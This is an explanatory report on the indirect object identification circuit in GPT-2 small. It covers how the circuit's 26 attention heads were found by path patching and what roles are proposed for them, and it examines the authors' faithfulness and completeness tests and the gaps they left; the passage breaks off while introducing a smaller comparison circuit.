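# Incompleteness of the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

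## The task, the model and the meaning of a circuit

The indirect object identification circuit is a set of 26 attention heads, small components inside the language model GPT-2 small. Together they let the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who worked at Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and UC Berkeley, described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They claimed that these heads account for most of the model's ability to complete such sentences, and they proposed a role for each group of heads. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders called it the most studied circuit in any language model in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*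 (2024). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, uses the task to check its own code because so many researchers have replicated it.

The circuit is incomplete if GPT-2 small uses components, or connections between components, that the circuit leaves out. It can be incomplete without being wrong. All 26 heads could work exactly as Wang and colleagues described in 2022, while a 27th head did the same job alongside them or information travelled between two of the heads by a route missing from the diagram. Wang and colleagues did not claim to have found everything, and they acknowledged "remaining gaps in our understanding" in their abstract.

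### GPT-2 small

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced four OpenAI language models of different sizes. It used the name GPT-2 only for the largest, and the smallest later became known as GPT-2 small. The paper lists 117 million parameters for the small model, while Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card lists 124 million. OpenAI trained the models on text from about eight million web documents to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

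For every token in a prompt, the model keeps a running list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream at that position. The list starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its place in the text. Twelve layers then update it in turn. Each consists of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which transforms the information within each position. Both read the residual stream and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original codes and everything earlier layers have written. A component in layer 9 can therefore read what a component in layer 0 wrote without a dedicated connection between them.

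Each attention layer has 12 heads, which makes 144 in all. Researchers write them as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The heads of one layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. A head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position, called the query, the key and the value. To decide what to write at position *i*, it goes through these steps:

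1. It multiplies the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, which gives one matching score per position.
2. It turns the scores into weights A<sub>ij</sub> that sum to one (the softmax function). These weights are the head's attention.
3. It adds up the values v<sub>j</sub> in proportion to the weights, Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, and writes a transformed version of the sum to the stream at *i*.

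Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. Suppose a head at the final "to" gives weight 0.8 to "Mary" and 0.1 to each "John". Its output then comes mostly from the value at "Mary". If an earlier head changes the query at "to", the weights may shift to "John", and the head will copy the wrong name even though its way of copying has not changed. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is completely separable from what it reads there. Much of the 2022 circuit consists of heads that affect the output only by changing where later heads attend.

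After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, one can estimate how much a single head's output adds to the logit for "Mary". The estimate is not exact because a normalising step rescales the whole stream just before the conversion.

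### The prompts

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object, or IO, and "John" is the subject. S1 is the first "John", S2 is the second, and END is the last position of the prompt, here the word "to", where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, using names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a short list of common words. Every filled-in word is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts. In most templates the subject hands something to the other person, but in two the subject says something to the other person after a long argument.

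Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the recipient, B is the subject, and the final A is the answer. Another set of prompts uses the same templates with three unrelated names.

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, who comes first |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, who comes second |
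| ABC | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | None |

An ABC prompt has the same grammar as a task prompt, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence favours Alice over Bob. Researchers take replacement values from ABC prompts when they switch off parts of the model.

### The logit difference

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the subject's name. If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0, "John" 11.5 and "the" 15.5, the logit difference is 15.0 − 11.5 = 3.5. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, so the logit difference equals the difference between the two log probabilities, and "Mary" is e<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 33, times as probable as "John". The logit for "the" doesn't affect this measure, even though "the" is the model's top prediction.

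Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. The model ranked the recipient above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave the recipient's name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scores each prompt as a success or a failure on its one-token answer, reports a 79.7% success rate for the same model. The gap is probably largely due to prompts like the invented one above, where a third word outranks both names. A circuit that explains the logit difference therefore explains the model's choice between the two names, but not its whole prediction.

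Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, defend the narrowness of the logit difference. Some components raise the logits of all names because a name should come next in the sentence, and the subtraction cancels their effect. The measure also suits the model's additive structure. A head that always subtracts one point from the logit of any repeated name adds one point to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do, whereas its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was. But in a run that strongly favours "John", crude damage to the model will lower John's logit, which raises the difference and looks like progress towards "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

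Experimenters often rescale the measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take a clean prompt and a corrupted one in which the recipient's name replaces S2, so that the right answer flips. They then run the corrupted prompt with one component restored to its clean value, and compute

(LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>).

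If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and 1.75 after the restoration, the result is 5.25/7 = 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are pieces of its computation and whose edges are the connections through which one piece affects another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their nodes are attention heads at particular token positions, and they leave all the MLPs running. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each head matters only at certain positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

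The meaning of "leaving something out" depends on how finely one divides the graph. Suppose a model has three components, X, Y and Z, one per layer. Each component reads everything before it, so the input connects to all three and to the output, X connects to Y, Z and the output, and so on, for ten edges in all. A path is a chain of edges from input to output. It can pass through or skip each component, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. An experimenter can remove X's contribution at three levels of precision.

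| What the experimenter replaces | Where the false value arrives | Paths left intact |
|---|---|---|
| Node X | Y, Z and the output | 4 of 8 |
| Edge X→Y | Y only | 6 of 8 |
| Path input→X→Y→Z→output | Z only, by way of Y | 7 of 8 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe one case in which X influences Z only through Y, and another in which X influences Z directly and Y only amplifies or dampens the signal. Replacing X's whole output gives the same result in both cases. Telling them apart requires replacing only what X sends directly to Z, a technique that Wang and colleagues introduced as path patching. They count a connection as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it passes through MLPs. Later work is often stricter and treats each MLP as a separate node.

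In the stricter graph of GPT-2 small, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) sets out, a head receives edges from every component in earlier layers, an MLP also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. *Certified Circuits* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in such a graph, with separate edges into each head's query, key and value. There are far more paths than edges. A path has 13 ways through each attention layer (one of the 12 heads, or none) and two ways past each MLP, which over 12 layers gives 26<sup>12</sup>, or nearly 10<sup>17</sup>, paths even without separating queries, keys and values. That is too many to test one by one, so most tests of the circuit remove nodes or edges in bulk.

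### Removing a component

Wang and colleagues test what the circuit does alone by switching off every head outside it and measuring the resulting logits. They call this a knockout, though the more common term is ablation. Ablating a head means replacing its output with another value, because later components still need an input. There are three common choices for this value.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a component's output with zeros. Its known fault is that nothing suggests zero is a neutral state for a component. If a head's output is around 5 on all text, later layers may rely on that value as a constant, and replacing it with zero then disrupts them in ways unrelated to names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this fault but still uses zero ablation in its main experiments. Wang and colleagues found the method's results noisy.

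Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Experimenters usually compute a separate average for each token position, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), so the value inserted at the fifth token is an average over the fifth tokens of the reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. The model really computes this value, but it carries details of the other prompt.

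A hypothetical head shows how the choices differ. It acts at S2 and writes three numbers, each with its own meaning. (A real head writes 768 numbers, which do not divide up so neatly.) The first marks that a name is present and is 5 on every prompt. The second encodes which name it is, so it varies from prompt to prompt, and it averages 0. The third marks that the name has occurred before. It is 4 on every ABBA or BABA prompt and 0 on every ABC prompt, where a third name fills the position.

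| Value at S2 | A name stands here | Which name | Name occurred before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over ABBA and BABA prompts | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from one ABC prompt | 5 | −1 | 0 |

Averaging removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. If the reference prompts were ABBA and BABA prompts, the average would lose the identity of the repeated name but keep the fact that a name was repeated, which is half the solution to the task. A head whose most useful signal is this repetition would then seem unimportant, because the ablation would leave that signal in place. Wang and colleagues therefore average over ABC prompts. They also average within each template separately. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so averaging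 across templates would blur grammatical information they want to preserve.

The choice of the other prompt similarly determines what information resample ablation removes. For the prompt "Mary and John … John", one can swap only the last name and take values from "Mary and John … Mary". This changes the recipient from Mary to John, which changes both the recipient's name and its place in the sentence. Taking values from "John and Mary … Mary" changes the name but not the place, so the ablation will not affect a head that tracks only the place.

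The reference prompts also determine what the circuit has to explain. Some components do the same thing on ABC prompts as on the real ones, such as recognising that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation preserves this behaviour, so the circuit doesn't need to include them. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the experimenter chooses between zero ablation, which requires the circuit to include the components that lead the model to predict a name, and mean ablation, which takes that prediction as given and requires only the components that select which name. The 2022 circuit covers only the selection, so it is incomplete in the relevant sense if it omits a head that helps to pick Mary over John, but not if it omits the components that lead GPT-2 small to expect a name.

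## The 26 attention heads reported in 2022

Wang and colleagues explain the model's preference for the recipient, a mean logit difference of 3.56, with a procedure of three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The model's structure limits where these steps can happen. Attention only runs backwards, so at "Mary" and at the first "John" the model has no information about the second "John". It can detect the repetition at S2 at the earliest, but it makes its prediction at END, a few tokens later. Some heads must therefore carry the information from S2 to END, and others must use it there to choose between the names. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the account runs as follows:

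- At "went", the token after the first "John", Previous Token Heads record that the token before it was "John".
- At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and Induction Heads attend to "went". Both groups write information about where the name stood before.
- At "to", S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the end of the prompt.
- Also at "to", the information enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and turns their attention away from "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

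Two other groups of heads in the circuit also act at END. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Backup Name Mover Heads copy names mainly when the Name Mover Heads are disabled. In the table, S1+1 is the token after S1.

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Record which token came before |
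| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Detect the repetition and its place |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Do the same by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turn the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
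| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Replace ablated Name Movers |

The groups add up to 26 heads. The abstracts on the ICLR 2023 conference website and for a NeurIPS 2022 workshop both give 28 heads in seven groups, but neither lists the heads. This report uses 26 because the full paper gives that number and lists every head in an appendix.

### Path patching

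Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage they chose a target, such as the final logits or the queries of a later head, and measured how strongly each earlier head directly affected it. They then studied the heads with the largest effects and made those heads the next target.

Path patching measures these direct effects. It needs an original prompt, a second prompt to take false values from, a sending head and one or more receivers. The original is always a task prompt, and the second is the matching ABC prompt. Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at END. The procedure runs the model four times:

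1. **Pass A.** Run the ABC prompt and store the output of every component.
2. **Pass B.** Run the original prompt and store the output of every component.
3. **Pass C.** Run the original prompt again with every attention head frozen at its value from pass B, except 7.9, which gets its value from pass A. Recompute the MLPs and the normalising steps. Record the query that 9.9 would form from the resulting residual stream.
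4. **Pass D.** Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded query into 9.9, and compute everything else as usual. Compare the logit difference with the model's normal one.

The freezing in pass C isolates the direct connection from 7.9 to 9.9. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 lie between these two heads and also affect the query of 9.9. If they were not frozen, a false output from 7.9 would change their outputs, and the recorded query would mix the effect of 7.9 with theirs. In pass D, head 7.9 has its true output again, so the false information enters the model only through the query of 9.9. The heads in layers 10 and 11 can still respond to the resulting change in the output of 9.9.

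A fall in the logit difference means the connection normally helps the model prefer the recipient, and a rise means it normally makes that preference weaker. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They measured a head's direct effect on the logits by using the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

This kind of search finds only heads that connect to a target already on the list. If it misses a head that passes useful information to the output, it also misses the heads that feed into that one. It can also miss many heads with small effects, because the researchers follow up only the heads that stand out. Neither problem is a reason to doubt the heads that the search does find.

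### Name Mover Heads

The search began by patching the direct path from each head at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The three Name Mover heads attend strongly to the recipient's name (IO), with an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Across 500 prompts, they compared how much attention a head gives to a name with how far its output points in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81 for both names. When a Name Mover attends to the wrong name, it therefore pushes the model towards predicting that name.

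The correlation might be specific to the task prompts, so the researchers also tested copying through the heads' weights. They took the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP and passed it through the part of the head that turns what it reads into what it writes, as if the head attended only to that token. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the original name was among the top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. The copy score is the percentage of samples in which it was. Over 1,000 samples, each of the three heads scored above 95%, while the average head scores below 20%.

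The two Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the Name Movers do but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their output reversed, they have a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads may help the model hedge its predictions.

Wang and colleagues found the eight Backup Name Movers after ablating all three Name Movers together to check for missed copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and picked the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another group, a choice they call arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble ordinary Name Movers, while one, 11.2, tends to copy the subject.

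### S-Inhibition Heads

If the Name Movers copy whatever they attend to, the model's answer depends on why they attend to Mary rather than John. Other heads can influence an attention head through its values, keys or queries. The values carry the names to be copied, so they didn't seem to explain the choice between them. The keys at IO probably couldn't explain it either, because they depend only on tokens that come before the second "John". That left the queries, which the Name Movers form at END, where information from the whole prompt is available.

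Four heads stood out when Wang and colleagues targeted these queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching the connections from all four at once made the Name Movers attend more to S1 and less to IO. The four heads therefore reduce attention to the subject, hence the name S-Inhibition. From END they attend mainly to S2 (average weight 0.51) rather than S1, so any information they use about the first "John" must already be present at the second.

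Later work on the model's weights supports this link and shows how narrow it is. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the matrix that determines what a head writes into 64 components, each able to write along only one line in the 768-dimensional residual stream. They calculated how well each component matches what Name Mover 9.9 reads to form its query. In each S-Inhibition Head, one or two components matched far better than the rest. In 8.6, the best component scored five standard deviations above the average.

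To check that these components matter when the model runs, they deleted the best one from each head in turn and measured how much more attention head 9.9 gives to IO than to S1. Deleting a single component generally cut this gap by 7% to 14%, but changing head 7.3 alone had little effect. Most of the head's 64 components therefore appear to have little to do with this task.

### The heads that detect the repetition

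The next target was the S-Inhibition Heads. Their values mattered most and their queries mattered little, which fits the idea that they copy information from S2. Four heads acting at S2 had a clear effect through these values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to S1+1.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are Duplicate Token Heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. To test whether they do this outside the task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens in the same order. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads in the model that attended most strongly from a repeated token to its earlier copy.

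Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are Induction Heads, a type of head that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. In the pattern A B … A, an Induction Head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B as the next token. It depends on a Previous Token Head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the first A to the position of B. The Induction Head finds B by matching the second A to this information.

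In the example, A is "John" and B is "went". To find the heads that leave the trace, Wang and colleagues path-patched into the Induction Heads' keys at S1+1 and found 2.2 and 4.11. On random tokens, these two heads attended most strongly to the previous token. In the same test, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern and among the 20 heads that contributed most to the next token.

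*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compares Induction Heads, and its results may explain why head 5.5 belongs to the circuit while head 5.1, in the same layer, does not. When a single token repeats, head 5.5 puts about 0.7 of its attention on the token that followed its first occurrence. Head 5.1 puts less than 0.3 there, and exceeds 0.7 only when two or more tokens in a row repeat. In the task prompts, "John" repeats, but the word before it usually doesn't.

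The evidence for the remaining three heads in these groups is weaker. Wang and colleagues found 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads' keys instead of their values, and called them "fuzzy" because their attention is less focused. Head 5.8 attends to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first in the prompt, but with a weight of less than 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the subject. Head 0.10 did not show up as a duplicate detector on random tokens. On ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the three heads amplify the signal that the other detectors write.

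The labels describe only what the heads do on these prompts. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% of them perform at least two unrelated tasks. One of the Backup Name Movers, 10.2, copies digits in text such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and helps complete web addresses. On both tasks, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer.

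### The position and token signals

Wang and colleagues distinguish two signals that the S-Inhibition Heads could use to keep attention away from John. The token signal would make the Name Movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs, and the position signal would make them avoid the position of S1, whatever name is there. In normal prompts both signals point to the same word, so the team built prompts in which they point to different words.

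The researchers ran the original prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs on another prompt, then let the rest of the model run normally. They used ordinary activation patching rather than path patching so that later heads could react to each other. The other prompt either kept or swapped the position of the repeated name, and it repeated the original subject, the original recipient, or an unrelated name, giving six combinations.

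Let S<sub>pos</sub> be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the recipient's place. Let S<sub>tok</sub> be 1 if the token signal names the subject, 0 if it names somebody unrelated and −1 if it names the recipient. Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference is approximately

2.31 S<sub>pos</sub> + 0.99 S<sub>tok</sub>.

The table applies the formula to an original prompt of the form "Mary and John … John", where the correct answer is Mary. The first column shows the prompt that supplies the S-Inhibition outputs.

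| Source of the outputs | S<sub>pos</sub> | S<sub>tok</sub> | Formula | Measured | Measured − formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 | 0.25 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| John and Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 0.45 |
| John and Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 | 0.33 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 | 0.35 |
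| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 | 0.14 |

The position signal is more than twice as strong as the token signal. Reversing only the position signal lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model predicts John over Mary even though the token signal still favours Mary. Reversing only the token signal lowers the difference to 1.77, which leaves Mary ahead. Reversing both signals in just four of the model's 144 heads makes the Name Movers attend to S1 and copy "John", and gives John a lead almost as large as Mary's normal lead.

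The two effects are also nearly additive. Reversing the position signal lowers the result by 4.54 points when the token signal is intact, 4.41 when it is random and 4.93 when it is reversed. If the signals interacted strongly, these drops would differ much more.

The formula's predictions are too low in every row, by 0.28 on average, which is about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). A least-squares fit to the six measurements gives exactly the published coefficients, 2.31 and 0.99, plus a constant of 0.28 that the published formula leaves out. Adding the constant cuts the average error to about 0.10. It represents a small preference for the right name that doesn't depend on the S-Inhibition outputs. This preference could come from a route that bypasses these four heads, but six averages are weak evidence for that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark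 for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on new prompts and fitted 0.048 + 2.005 S<sub>pos</sub> + 0.768 S<sub>tok</sub>. The position signal again has the larger coefficient, but the constant is close to zero.

Merullo and colleagues showed that the position signal can work without any information from the prompt. They replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector taken from its weights, scaled it up or down, and measured where head 9.9 attended on 200 task prompts, half in each name order. Scaling the vector one way made 9.9 attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way did the same for the second, regardless of which name was the subject. The vector contained no names, so it could only have selected a position.

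### Where the position signal comes from

Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads both attend to positions that depend on where S1 is, so they are plausible sources of the position signal. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with values from prompts in which the repeated name is in a different position. The drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they did the same to the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-Inhibition Heads may get the token signal directly from S2, where the word "John" is part of their input.

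This left open which positional information the model uses. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2. They had added text to the start of the prompts, which moves every name but keeps that distance, and the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). The test rules out a dependence on absolute position, but it cannot show that the model uses distance. Swapping the two names changes the distance, but also which name comes first and which follows "and". Variengien included the encoding of this signal in the published list of open problems from Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*.

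In 2024, Kissane and colleagues studied the signal using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output into a small number of active features, each ideally with one meaning. They switched off the features of attention layer 5 one at a time and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated token that earlier stood just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal marks whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

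They tested the idea without the autoencoder. At S2, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6, which contain all four Induction Heads, with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing these outputs counts as 0%. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept only 43%.

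The first result is strong evidence against distance, because the signal remained when the distance changed. The second shows that the word "and" matters, though the remaining 43% could come from other cues, or from "alongside" having part of the same effect. The finding also fits how Induction Heads work. They attend to S1+1, which in the original templates is "and" if the subject comes first and a verb if the subject comes second. An Induction Head can therefore distinguish the two orders by this token, without counting tokens. The experiment did not involve layers 0 and 3, which contain the Duplicate Token Heads, so it does not show what those heads write.

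### Why the result mattered in 2022

Wang and colleagues wrote that, before their paper, most mechanistic interpretability work either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger models in broad terms. Their circuit covered a natural-language task in a model OpenAI had trained on ordinary web text, and it ran from the names in the prompt to the logits. They believed their work was the largest attempt of its kind. Nanda, who recorded a discussion of the paper with three of its authors, called the circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

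The task helped because a sentence with two names has a clear right answer, a simple procedure solves it, and researchers can generate thousands of prompts that differ in exactly one respect. They could therefore assign specific roles to specific heads and test those roles by intervening on the model. However, success on this task provides little evidence about behaviours that no short procedure describes. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of them did not attend to either name.

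Several details surprised the researchers and gave others material for further study. The position signal is a kind of pointer, because the heads pass on where a name is and a later head retrieves the name itself. Induction Heads, previously known for predicting the next token in a repeated sequence, here help to rule out a name at a different position. Some heads push the output away from the right answer, and others take over when the Name Movers fail.

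Merullo and colleagues later used the circuit's list of connected heads to study how heads communicate through their weights, and Mueller and colleagues still used its heads in 2025 for baseline experiments on locating the position and token signals. Because the paper names each head in the circuit and assigns it a role, other researchers can check each part of the explanation separately. They can also test the whole circuit, as Wang and colleagues first did by ablating every head outside it. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

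## The authors' own tests and the gaps they found

The 87% figure measures faithfulness, one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for judging their circuit, along with completeness and minimality. All three compare values of F, the mean logit difference over the task prompts. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56. To compute F(C) for the circuit C, the researchers mean-ablate every head outside it, using averages from ABC prompts. F(C∖K) is the circuit's score after they also ablate a set of heads K, and F(M∖K) is the full model's score after they ablate only K.

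- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit alone does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, the incompleteness score, to be small for every subset K of the circuit. Circuit and model should stay alike when both lose the same heads.
- Minimality requires, for every head v in the circuit, some set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each head should matter in at least one situation.

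The faithfulness gap is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which puts F(C) at about 3.10.

### Two parallel circuits

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to show why a small gap is not enough. The model runs two identical circuits, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, in parallel. The circuits share no components, and an OR operation combines their results, so the model succeeds if either one works. Suppose success means a logit difference of 3.5, failure means 0, and a researcher has found only C<sub>1</sub>.

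| Removed from both | C<sub>1</sub> alone | Full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| C<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

C<sub>1</sub> matches the model perfectly when nothing is removed. The omission shows only when the researcher removes C<sub>1</sub> and the model still performs the task. An explanation that included both circuits would match the model for every K, because removing one circuit would leave the other in both the explanation and the model, and removing both would leave neither. The faithfulness gap is the incompleteness score for an empty K, so every complete circuit is also faithful, though a faithful circuit can be badly incomplete.

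Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce two perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely on a narrow set of prompts, where two mechanisms that behave differently on most text may happen to produce the same output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reuse the example and attribute most of the incompleteness in published circuits to OR connections, where either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Circuit searches usually run the model normally and replace one component's output with a value from a corrupted prompt. In an OR connection, this replacement changes nothing, so the search can discard a component that the model uses. Starting from a corrupted prompt and restoring one component at a time avoids the problem, because restoring either component brings the answer back. But that method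 fails for AND connections, where both components are necessary, because restoring only one has no effect.

The path patching that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 starts from a normal run, so it has the weakness that Chen and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by ablating the three Name Movers and searching again, which is how they found the Backup Name Movers. They report no similar search for the other groups of heads.

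### The search for a bad subset

A circuit of 26 heads has 2<sup>26</sup> subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues could not test them all, so they chose each subset K in one of three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each group of heads as a whole, and ran a greedy search for subsets with high incompleteness scores.

The random and whole-group removals gave only small scores, which made the circuit look complete, but the random draws were a weak test. The damaging subsets that the greedy search found had four to seven heads. A random subset contains 13 heads on average, and fewer than 1.5% of all subsets have seven or fewer, so ten random draws would probably not include even one that small.

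The whole-group result is also hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Without its three Name Movers, the full model's logit difference falls by only 5%, to about 3.4. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give 2.11 for the circuit without the same three heads. The gap between them gives an incompleteness score of about 1.3, more than a third of the original logit difference. Part of that gap may come from a different sample of prompts, because the appendix gives 2.62 for the intact circuit where the main text implies 3.10. Wang and colleagues do not explain why these two values differ.

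The greedy search builds K one head at a time:

1. Start with an empty K.
2. Draw ten heads at random from those still in the circuit.
3. Try removing each of the ten, and add the one with the largest effect to K.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger K.

Wang and colleagues ran this ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run. The highest score was 3.09.

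After the researchers remove a well-chosen K from both the circuit and the model, the two differ by up to 87% of the original logit difference, so a large gap counts against the circuit. The faithfulness result is also 87%, but that figure is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit keeps on its own, where higher is better. A gap of the size found here would arise, for example, if the model still scored 3.3 and the circuit scored 0.2.

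In the main text, Wang and colleagues say that their search for the worst subset maximises the incompleteness score. Their pseudocode instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, and it never runs the full model. If their code followed the pseudocode, the search did not directly maximise incompleteness, and a search that did might find a subset with a larger gap.

One of the sets consists of a Negative Name Mover (10.7), an Induction Head (5.5) and both Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11). Another consists of two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because the sets mix heads from different groups, Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing, and they left the question to future work. All four listed sets contain at least one Induction Head and at least one Previous Token Head. GPT-2 small may therefore have another way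 of detecting the repeated name, but four sets are too few to establish that.

Later researchers, whom Chen and colleagues follow, considered the sampling of K too unreliable and changed the test. They ablate the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls, which in the 2022 notation means checking only the subset K = C. This test takes little compute and would detect the omission of C<sub>2</sub> in the imaginary model. However, if two components are both necessary, removing either one breaks the behaviour, so a circuit that lists only one of them passes. A circuit can therefore be complete in the newer sense without being able to do the task, which the 2022 definition rules out.

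### A smaller circuit with a smaller gap

Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit for comparison. It contains the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, two Induction Heads, two Duplicate Token Heads and the two Previous Token Heads. These 13 heads are half of the full circuit. The naive circuit leaves out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and the three "fuzzy" heads.

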